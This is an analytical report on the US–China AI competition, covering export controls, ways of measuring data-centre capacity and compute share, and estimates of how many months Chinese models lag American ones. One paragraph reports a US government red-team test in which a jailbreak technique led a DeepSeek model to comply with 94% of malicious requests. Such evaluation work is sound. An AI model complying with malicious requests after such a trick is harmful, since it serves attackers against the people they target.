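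Even a lead of several years may not be decisive. The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did so in August 1949. The four-year American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe, largely because American leaders weren't willing to use the bomb for that purpose. A lead in AI might be easier to use, since hacking and economic pressure fall well short of nuclear war. But anyone who claims that a lead of a few months will be decisive should be able to explain how the United States would use it.

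### Why China's lead would be worse

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said at a Breitbart News event in March that if China wins the AI race, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has cast America as the superhero in the race and China as the supervillain.

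In Anthropic's more careful version of the argument, dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse. AI could do the watching, and some of the punishing, without them. China's government already uses facial recognition and monitoring of communications against minorities in Xinjiang, and it has sold surveillance tools to other governments. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When a US government center used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

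Some of these harms don't depend on who is ahead. Beijing can run a surveillance state, including in Xinjiang, with year-old models, so an American lead wouldn't end it. Nor would a lead make DeepSeek's models refuse more requests, though they would be less capable. But a lead could affect China's power abroad, including how well its hackers break into foreign networks, which systems other governments buy, and how a war over Taiwan might go. The argument only requires a premise about those effects, which is easier to defend than a general claim about each government's values.

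The premise also leaves room for outcomes between American and Chinese dominance. Anthropic's own bad scenario is close to a tie. An American ally may strongly prefer Washington to Beijing and still not want its hospitals and army to depend entirely on American companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies as a group should host the world's AI infrastructure. By that standard, a new data center in Norway or Japan would be a gain, though it would not count toward an objective that compared only the United States with China.

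### Whether Washington can change the pace

Republicans who share the aim disagree sharply about how to achieve it. Mast and Banks want to deny China AI chips. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress oversight of sales, and Banks's GAIN AI Act would let American buyers claim advanced chips before exporters could send them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. In *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), Banks hopes for a red line under which the United States would "never send" its AI chips to China. Mast assumes that China's military will also use any chip sold there for civilian use.

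The former officials at American Global Strategies think this is almost backward. They write that controls on general-purpose AI technology "may already have outlived their usefulness", because China is developing substitutes and American companies are losing sales. They would restrict only a few key bottlenecks and focus on faster permits, lower taxes and more visas for skilled immigrants. They predict that whoever ends up with the largest AI ecosystem will have a significant presence in the Chinese market. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* similarly warns that the bill would speed China up, and forecasts that in ten years China will have enormous amounts of electricity and compute.

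The controls seem to have changed the relative pace so far. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei's chips provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Huawei's output grew by half in that year, Nvidia's would have to triple for the share to halve. Chinese executives have complained that the shortage of chips holds them back. Anthropic also lists leaks in the controls. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their best models in Southeast Asian data centers that the controls did not then cover. One study Anthropic cites projects that, with tighter rules, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

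Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry and technology, recently changed his mind in the same direction. His Hoover Institution essay *America and China* (November 12, 2026) contrasts a "lawyerly society" in the United States with an "engineering state" in China. He used to think China was better placed for the long run because, if it could solve its shortage of compute, it would have almost every other advantage. China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States, and is building 39 nuclear plants while the United States is building none. It also has more AI researchers, and 84% of its people are optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

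Wang now doubts that it will solve the shortage soon. He puts the American lead at six to nine months in models and about seven to one in compute, and says the compute gap is still widening. He expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. But American policy explains only part of his change of view and of the lead he describes. Beijing's own actions explain a good deal of the rest. It restricts purchases of Nvidia chips so that companies will buy Chinese ones, and founders remember how it went after the businesses of Alibaba founder Jack Ma in 2020. The wider Chinese economy is also weak.

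His forecast and the one from Brookings hardly conflict. In both, China could be close to solving its compute problem in the later 2030s, and supporters and critics of the controls disagree about whether ten years is a long time. *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*, from the think tank CSIS, calls restricting technology "a delaying action at best" and argues that talent, infrastructure and wide access to innovation will settle the contest. Much of the dispute over chips is about when AI will matter most. People who expect transformative AI by 2028 see a delay of several years as exactly what the policy should achieve. Those who expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, think the same delay would shut American companies out of their largest foreign market and leave them with a stronger competitor at the end.

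### One objective instead of many

A single objective would help most with decisions that no one now thinks of as AI policy. Officials who approve power lines and officials who grant visas both affect how fast American AI grows, but they follow different laws and report to different bosses. American Global Strategies complains that Washington treats such matters as "isolated debates" and wants Congress to write the AI Action Plan into law so that the next president can't simply reverse it. The Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026) also presents its proposals as one connected approach to keeping the lead.

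Without such an objective, the list of aims tends to grow. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, reduced the Action Plan to three priorities for Congress: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Two months later, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the administration was also asking Congress to protect children, deal with the local effects of data centers and prevent censorship. These are sensible aims for a government, but an official can't tell from the list what to do when two of them conflict.

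But the slogan doesn't give the official an answer either. Mast and the former officials both want America to win, yet one side would use that aim to refuse a chip sale that the other would use it to approve. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump sees the China threat* (2026), Representative Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee, endorses Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead in AI. His own bill toward that end asks for voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for training models. The bill may be useful, but an aim that justifies both a ban on chip sales and voluntary data guidelines does little to coordinate anyone.

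A numerical objective might work better. If the goal were a 12-month lead, officials considering a sale would have to estimate how many weeks it would take off that lead, and others could check the estimate later. They would still disagree, but evidence could settle the disagreement. This is the best argument for the explicit version of the objective, and it works only if the number is a good proxy for what the country wants. Someone would also need the authority to apply it. In the RealClearPolitics op-ed *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), Frances Townsend, who was President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, calls for the new Super Intelligence Force to take up the cause of winning.

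### The space race as a precedent

Supporters often point to the Moon landing as proof that a national goal can work. In the introduction to the Action Plan, quoted in The Hill, Trump's advisers wrote that the United States must win in AI "just like we won the space race". Babin also cites the Moon landing, and American Global Strategies says the space race inspired a generation and produced decades of useful technology.

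The precedent does support setting a clear goal. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked his vice president whether there was any space program in which the United States could win. Kennedy settled on landing a person on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union was ahead, and the Moon appealed partly because it was far enough away to give American engineers time to catch up. Everyone could understand the goal and see whether the country had met it. One agency, NASA, was responsible for it, and at the peak in 1966 Congress gave it more than 4% of federal spending.

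AI has no single goal comparable to landing on the Moon. Anthropic denies that there is a finish line, Mast and Banks speak of an "indefinite race", and the former officials call it a marathon. Private companies, which answer to shareholders and customers, build the models and pay for most of the data centers. Apollo is also an awkward example for anyone who wants a lasting lead. The last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972, less than three and a half years after the first arrived, and Congress had lost interest in paying for the program once the race was won.

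Kennedy's goal also differed in form from the one people now propose for AI. He wanted to beat the Soviet Union, but he promised a landing by a certain date, and the United States could keep that promise whether or not the Soviets succeeded. In the terms used earlier, he chose an absolute objective for relative reasons. An American president could do the same with AI by promising, for example, a certain amount of data center capacity by 2030, or repairs to the software that runs the power grid before a given date. Americans could then check the result without estimating what China had done.

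## Data center capacity as a measure

Anyone could check a target of a certain number of gigawatts by 2030, because substations and cooling towers are visible in satellite images. But a gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and the amount of AI work a country gets from it depends on its chips and how heavily they are used. China currently gets much less compute from each gigawatt than the United States does, so comparing gigawatts makes the two countries look closer in compute than they are.

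### From the power line to the finished calculation

A new data center usually needs a connection to the electricity grid. Getting one takes one to three years on average in the United States, and up to seven in northern Virginia, according to the June 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Winter-Levy and a colleague. Developers who can't wait that long generate their own power. The Colossus site in Tennessee, for example, uses gas turbines with a capacity of about 460 megawatts. A count of grid connections would therefore miss some of the country's most important AI sites.

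Cooling and electrical losses use up part of a data center's power before it reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A site with a PUE of 1.25 that draws 1,000 megawatts delivers 800 to its servers. Memory, networking and ordinary processors use part of that 800. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts a site's total draw at roughly twice that of its AI chips, so about 500 of the 1,000 megawatts reach the chips.

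How much compute those 500 megawatts yield depends on how many operations each chip performs per watt. Analysts often count in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that can do about 2,000 trillion simple (8-bit) calculations a second. With three generations of Nvidia chips, the same site would have:

| Chip | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
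|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 400 watts | 1.25 million | 0.32 | 0.4 million |
| H100 (2022) | 700 watts | 0.71 million | 1 | 0.71 million |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 watts | 0.5 million | 2.5 | 1.25 million |

The newest chips give the site about three times as much compute as the oldest, using the same electricity and fewer than half as many chips. A country that replaced its old chips with new ones could triple its compute without increasing its data center capacity in gigawatts.

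H100-equivalents measure how much computing chips can do at full capacity, but chips often do less. Some racks are empty, some chips have no work, and busy chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If the B200s in the table worked only 30% of the time, they would do about as much computing as the A100s working 95% of the time. China's government wants the country's data centers to use at least 60% of their capacity, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. That target suggests that many of them now use less.

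Analysts have worked through these steps from outside for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of the site and counted the cooling units. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and the type and size of each cooling unit indicate how much heat it can remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. A third zone of the campus had nearly identical buildings but far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably didn't house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

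About 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies that rate to the site and estimates that the three buildings already running use 170 megawatts. Satellite images don't show which chips are installed, so the paper infers the types from Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, allowing four months for installation. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, but even after a close study of one of China's largest AI sites, the 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

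That works out to roughly 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little more than 200 megawatts by December 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the Texas site gets roughly 1,200 per megawatt, about two and a half times as much compute for the same power.

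### Which data centers to count

Companies announce far more capacity than they build in any one year. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* put the combined potential of OpenAI's announced partnerships at nearly 40 gigawatts, and projected that all American data centers together would grow by 15.5 gigawatts in 2026. A building that looks nearly finished may still be far from ready. One Horinger building lacked only a few cooling towers in February 2025, but Epoch AI's researchers did not consider it operational until May 2026.

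Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that an American project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips. They calculate that one more year of delay would cost a 100-megawatt site about $550 million over its life, more than if electricity prices doubled. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Chinese builders routinely finish a data center of that size in under 12 months. A year-end count of operating sites can therefore miss much of what China will have running a year later.

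Everlyn and her colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers building by building, put American capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese capacity at more than 24. They separately count another 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with delivery dates and 30 that companies have only announced. Adding all three would give China 74 gigawatts, more than the United States has in operation.

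They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. Rystad, an energy research company, estimated China's capacity at 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expected 40 by the end of 2026, according to Energy Connects' *China's data centre capacity to double, boosting power demand by 2030*. That is two-thirds more than the SemiAnalysis figure for roughly the same date.

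All of these totals include data centers that store bank records or stream video. Industry Asia Pacific reports that Rystad expects AI and other high-performance computing to make up only 48% of Chinese capacity by 2030. Operators can't simply move AI into spare space in other data centers, because modern AI servers often need more than ten times as much power per rack as the industry average. This is partly why China has had many vacant data centers and a shortage of AI capacity at the same time. Location was another reason. The Star's *China sees glut of AI data centres* (2024) reported that many of the new AI sites were far from the country's technology centers.

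In the newest forecast for the United States, *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026), DIGITIMES expects a substantial American lead in installed capacity through 2030. Rystad expects China to pass 60 gigawatts that year. Together, the two forecasts give a ratio of about 2 to 1, which would be a decline from 2.3 to 1 if China has 24 gigawatts now, but an increase from 1.4 to 1 if it has 40. Because analysts disagree so much about China's current capacity, their forecasts can't establish whether the American lead is growing.

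American politics could change the forecast too. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) names electricity supply and local government as major constraints, and says Democrat Gina Hinojosa's election as governor of Texas has made new projects there less certain.

### How large the American lead in compute is

The American lead looks much larger in AI chips than in data centers of all kinds. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%, a ratio of more than 5 to 1. Their figures come from an Epoch AI dataset that sorts large clusters by location. Dan Wang gives a more recent ratio of roughly 7 to 1 in his Hoover Institution essay, but he does not explain how he reached it.

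Epoch AI has also counted chips by owner, starting from chip companies' reported sales and using company disclosures and analysts' estimates to work out who bought them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's quarterly figures. These five alone therefore owned about 14 times as much AI compute as all Chinese companies combined.

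The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Including it would raise China's share to around 9% and reduce the ratio to about 8 to 1, close to Wang's figure.

The choice of unit matters about as much as the smuggling. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures capacity in gigawatts, and puts China's share at 11%. Chinese companies' chips perform fewer operations per watt, so counting power instead of operations doubles China's share.

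Chip production indicates how each country's total capacity will change. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate of 2026 production, measured in equivalents of the B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips. It puts chips designed by American companies, wherever they are made, at 6.89 million and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much of the specialized memory that AI chips need as Huawei, and will get about 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte of it. Together those advantages would give Nvidia roughly a hundred times Huawei's output.

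Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* adds one more comparison, the electricity that data centers actually used in 2024. Depending on what one counts, the American advantage over China is anywhere from less than 2 to 1 to more than 100 to 1:

| What the figures count | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by all data centers, 2024 | 184–231 terawatt-hours | 140 terawatt-hours | 1.3–1.7 | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
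| Capacity of all data centers, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | 24 gigawatts | 2.3 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| AI clusters by location, 2025 | 75% of world | 14% of world | 5.4 | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | 5% | 14 | Epoch AI |
| New AI chips, 2026 | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei) | 43–111 | Feith |

The last row exaggerates how fast the US lead will grow, because China also gets chips from abroad. The first two rows understate the US lead in AI, because they include so much ordinary computing. The evidence suggests that the United States has between 5 and 14 times as much compute within its borders that can train and run AI models as China has within its own.

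### The count that puts China first

A Chinese institute has nonetheless credited China with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States with 31%. Intelligent computing is the Chinese term for computing on AI chips rather than on ordinary servers or scientific supercomputers.

Chinese official figures are hard to compare even with one another. The industry ministry put the country's intelligent computing at 90 exaflops, or 90 billion billion calculations a second, at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the figure was 788 exaflops six months later. The 788 refers to 16-bit calculations, and the 90 almost certainly refers to 32-bit ones, which use longer numbers and take an AI chip much more time. The increase therefore does not mean that China's stock of chips grew ninefold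 in half a year. Comparing China's 16-bit total with another country's 32-bit total would make China's capacity look many times too large.

The choice of unit may not fully explain the 39%. *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, gives the official total as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion calculations a second, at 16-bit precision. If the official total is also in 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. That roughly agrees with the estimate from Epoch AI, an American research group, of nearly 2 million for China, including the smuggled chips.

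The disagreement must then be about everyone else's compute. If 1.6 million H100-equivalents were 39% of the world's total, the world would have about 4 million, but Google alone had about 5 million at the end of 2025. Unless the 39% describes a much earlier year, the institute must have missed most American-owned compute. One likely gap is the chips that American companies design for their own use, since Google's alone come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents.

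Other official Chinese sources don't rank China first. The National Data Administration report that CCPIT summarizes ranks it second in intelligent computing. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, put China's share of the world's computing power of all kinds at 26%, behind the United States.

### What money and electricity can buy

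China reportedly plans to spend nearly $300 billion on data centers, but that may not be enough to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's first 81,000 H100-equivalents cost $6.4 billion, including the buildings. At that price, $300 billion would buy about 8 gigawatts and 3.8 million H100-equivalents, which is less than Google already owned at the end of 2025. Better Chinese chips would let the same money buy more computing power, but the largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

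China is far ahead in electricity generation. It generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. That year China added the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that OpenAI has cited, according to its National Energy Administration, while the United States added about 49, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce much less over a year than they would if they ran constantly at their rated capacity. China would still be well ahead after correcting for that.

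*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) examines how China's electricity supply could help it narrow the gap in AI. A country with plenty of cheap electricity can afford to run inefficient chips. Huawei can use two and a half times as much power as an American company for the same compute, as it does at Horinger, without straining the grid. Data centers accounted for just 1.2% of China's electricity demand in 2025, according to Rystad.

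Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that China already has more than enough power and land to run every AI chip it can plausibly make. Its bottleneck is chips, which extra power plants don't produce. American companies can buy the chips but often have to wait for power. Growth in gigawatts is therefore a good measure of progress on the American bottleneck but a poor one for China's. If China built another 10 gigawatts of data centers and couldn't fill them with chips, its measured capacity would rise but its AI companies would be no better off.

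### Host, owner or renter

Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company. The compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership, and Chinese by use. The Carnegie figures are based on location and Epoch AI's chip figures on ownership, so neither would count those chips as China's.

Chinese companies rent a great deal of compute this way. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on a report in the South China Morning Post, puts their remote access to foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about half the compute that Epoch AI's estimates imply was inside China at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all the compute they use, so a count by owner attributes most of it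 to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies.

The Commerce Department restricted the foreign rentals in November 2026. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, companies need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Parekh (2026), in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*, lists renting, smuggled chips and distillation as the three sources of American help that Washington and American AI companies tried to cut off that month.

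If the rule works, Chinese developers could lose about a third of the compute available to them. Counts of capacity by location or by owner would show no change, because the chips in Malaysia were never in China and would keep the same owners. A government that judged its progress by either count would see no benefit from one of its most important policies against China. The cloud companies would probably rent the same chips to other customers, some of them American, so American use could also rise without anyone building a data center.

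Location still matters for other purposes. A country can tax and inspect a data center on its own soil, and in a war it can make sure its military can use it. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compare a group of countries that hosts much of the world's AI compute to the oil exporters in OPEC, which gain influence because they can hold back supply. They add that the host doesn't automatically control the models that run there, and that a model without updates from its developer soon falls behind.

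The count by use is the most relevant to the goal of growing AI faster than China, because it shows which country's developers have the compute. It is also the hardest to make, since rental contracts are private. The new rule might help with this count too, if the Commerce Department learns from license applications how much compute Chinese customers are renting.

Even counting capacity by who uses it leaves some awkward cases. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. For example, an American firm might run a Chinese open-weight model in an American cloud company's data center in Virginia. That capacity would count as American by location, owner and user, but it would be extending the reach of a Chinese model.

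### What capacity predicts

Compute limits how many people a country's AI companies can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. Over several years, it is probably the best single indicator of how much AI a country will be able to use. It is a weaker guide to which country will have the best model next year, partly because developers train frontier models on a small part of a country's total compute.

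ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated from demand that China needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, about 128,000 for training models and the rest for serving users. If chips were in use only 20% of the time overall, meeting the same demand would require 2.8 million. Counting in H100-equivalents also gives more weight to training than to serving users. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale to China under the export controls, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, but it moves data in and out of memory very quickly. According to a companion ChinaTalk analysis, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at serving users, although it counts as only a small fraction of an H100. China may therefore be closer to the United States in serving users than the totals suggest.

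American totals include a lot of computing capacity that isn't used for frontier models. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Epoch AI concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates OpenAI's share at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to its estimate for all of China. If the Chinese government gave one developer half the country's chips, that developer would have roughly half as much compute as OpenAI, but every other Chinese company would be left with far fewer chips.

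Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only 3 of the more than 60 very large AI sites on Epoch AI's July list were in China. The largest site in the world, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as the Horinger site in China.

A developer with one site like Horinger could still train a strong model. If the site's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed for three months, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 calculations, more than ten times what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Huawei's chips might not work together that well in practice. Better methods, however, could bring the model closer to the frontier. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that Chinese developers were catching up in September with less compute by being more efficient. Federal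 agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told her that this wasn't the only explanation for the progress.

The new restrictions will test how much a country's position at the frontier depends on compute. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that tighter export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips and still keep pace, capacity will look like a poor predictor of who has the best models. If they fall further behind, it would be harder to tell how much the lost compute mattered, because the restrictions on distillation arrived in the same month.

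## The lead time of frontier models as a measure

Stating the American lead in months avoids comparing raw test scores, but the result still depends heavily on the choice of tests, dates and models. In the spring of 2026, estimates of the lead over one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, ranged from about two months to about eight.

### A worked example

The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a test, or an index that combines several tests.
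2. Pick a score and find the date when the first American model reached it.
3. Find the date when the first Chinese model reached it.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.
5. Repeat for other scores and average the results.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag between proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight ones. It did so on December 3, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The first proprietary model to score at least that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so the lag was 64 days.

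Other dates for measuring the lag would have been just as defensible. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to release the weights on November 4 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The model was still the best open-weight model on the day Raschka was writing, so he also counted the lag up to that day.

| Date counted for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Days after Claude Fable 5.1 |
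|---|---|
| Launch, October 23 | 52 |
| Publication of the weights, November 4 | 64 |
| Day of the comparison, December 3 | 93 |

The last figure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Averaging over releases therefore gives a shorter lag than averaging over days. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were 130, 95 and 64 days behind at release, an average of 96. If Chinese developers always released a model two months behind the frontier, but only every four months, their best model would be six months behind just before each release, and the average over all days would be four months. If they slowed to one release every eight months, the lag at release would still be two months, but the daily average would rise to six.

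### How four institutions measure it

Epoch AI estimates the American lead for each day and averages the results. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag is the time since that date. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. It raises the average, so seven months is a poor guide to the lag in any particular month since then.

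The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a range from 141 to 147. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, when developers began training them to reason step by step, so that range covers about five months of progress. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical method to state this uncertainty directly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

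The US government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a question is then:

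p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the DeepSeek model's lag at about eight months. CAISI scored the model at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. The 460-point gap therefore multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

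CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, responded to its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models by saying that "American AI dominates" (NIST). The department clearly welcomes findings that the lead is large. But CAISI chose the tests for its 2026 evaluation before seeing the results, and it published the scores for each test.

Artificial Analysis gives each model a single score on its Intelligence Index and usually reports the lead in points. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (April 30, 2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 points, the two best open-weight models 54 each, and GPT-5.5 60. Others have converted the points into months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb matched each open-weight model with the earliest proprietary model at the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6, which put it only 2.2 months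 behind. Because Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, Raschka used the company's separate Progress Index to compare models over several years.

Rankings on the Intelligence Index can change quickly. In October, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. By December 4, after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, the Chinese model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

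Stanford University's annual AI Index measures the lead in performance rather than in months. Its 2026 edition, which Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covered, uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The Next Web (2026) described this as a lead of less than three percentage points, apparently because the 39-point gap is about 2.7% of 1,464.

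That percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a small lead. It is also weak evidence of how well the models do difficult work, since most voters can't check whether a long proof or a large program is correct. The Arena lead isn't comparable with the American lead of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major tests that the AI Index gives for May 2023, because those figures compare shares of questions answered correctly.

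### Estimates in 2026

David Sacks's White House estimate of three to six months dates from 2025 and is now out of date. Some later estimates are also expert judgments. In July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert wrote in his newsletter Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Dan Wang also gave no calculation for the six to nine months in his November Hoover Institution essay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the hours a person would need, and found open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's average of four months for January to May 2026.

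| Lag | Date | Models compared | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (4–14) | 2023–2025 | Chinese and American | ECI, daily average | Epoch AI |
| 3 months | October 2025 | Open and closed | ECI | Epoch AI |
| 8 months | May 2026 | Chinese and American | CAISI's tests | NIST |
| 4 months | May 2026 | Open and closed | ECI | Epoch AI |
| 3.4 months | June 2026 | Open and closed | Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb |
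| 3–5 months | July 2026 | Either comparison | Judgment | Interconnects |
| 4.4 months | September 2026 | Open and closed | Length of tasks | Mozilla |
| 6–9 months | November 2026 | Chinese and American | Judgment | Hoover Institution |
| 3 months | December 2026 | Open and closed | Progress Index | Raschka |

Analysts often use the lag of open-weight models to estimate China's lag, because Chinese developers have published the weights of nearly all their leading models, while the best American models are closed. By this measure, China is three to nine months behind in most of the 2026 estimates. CAISI's estimate of eight months may now be too high, since it predates both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

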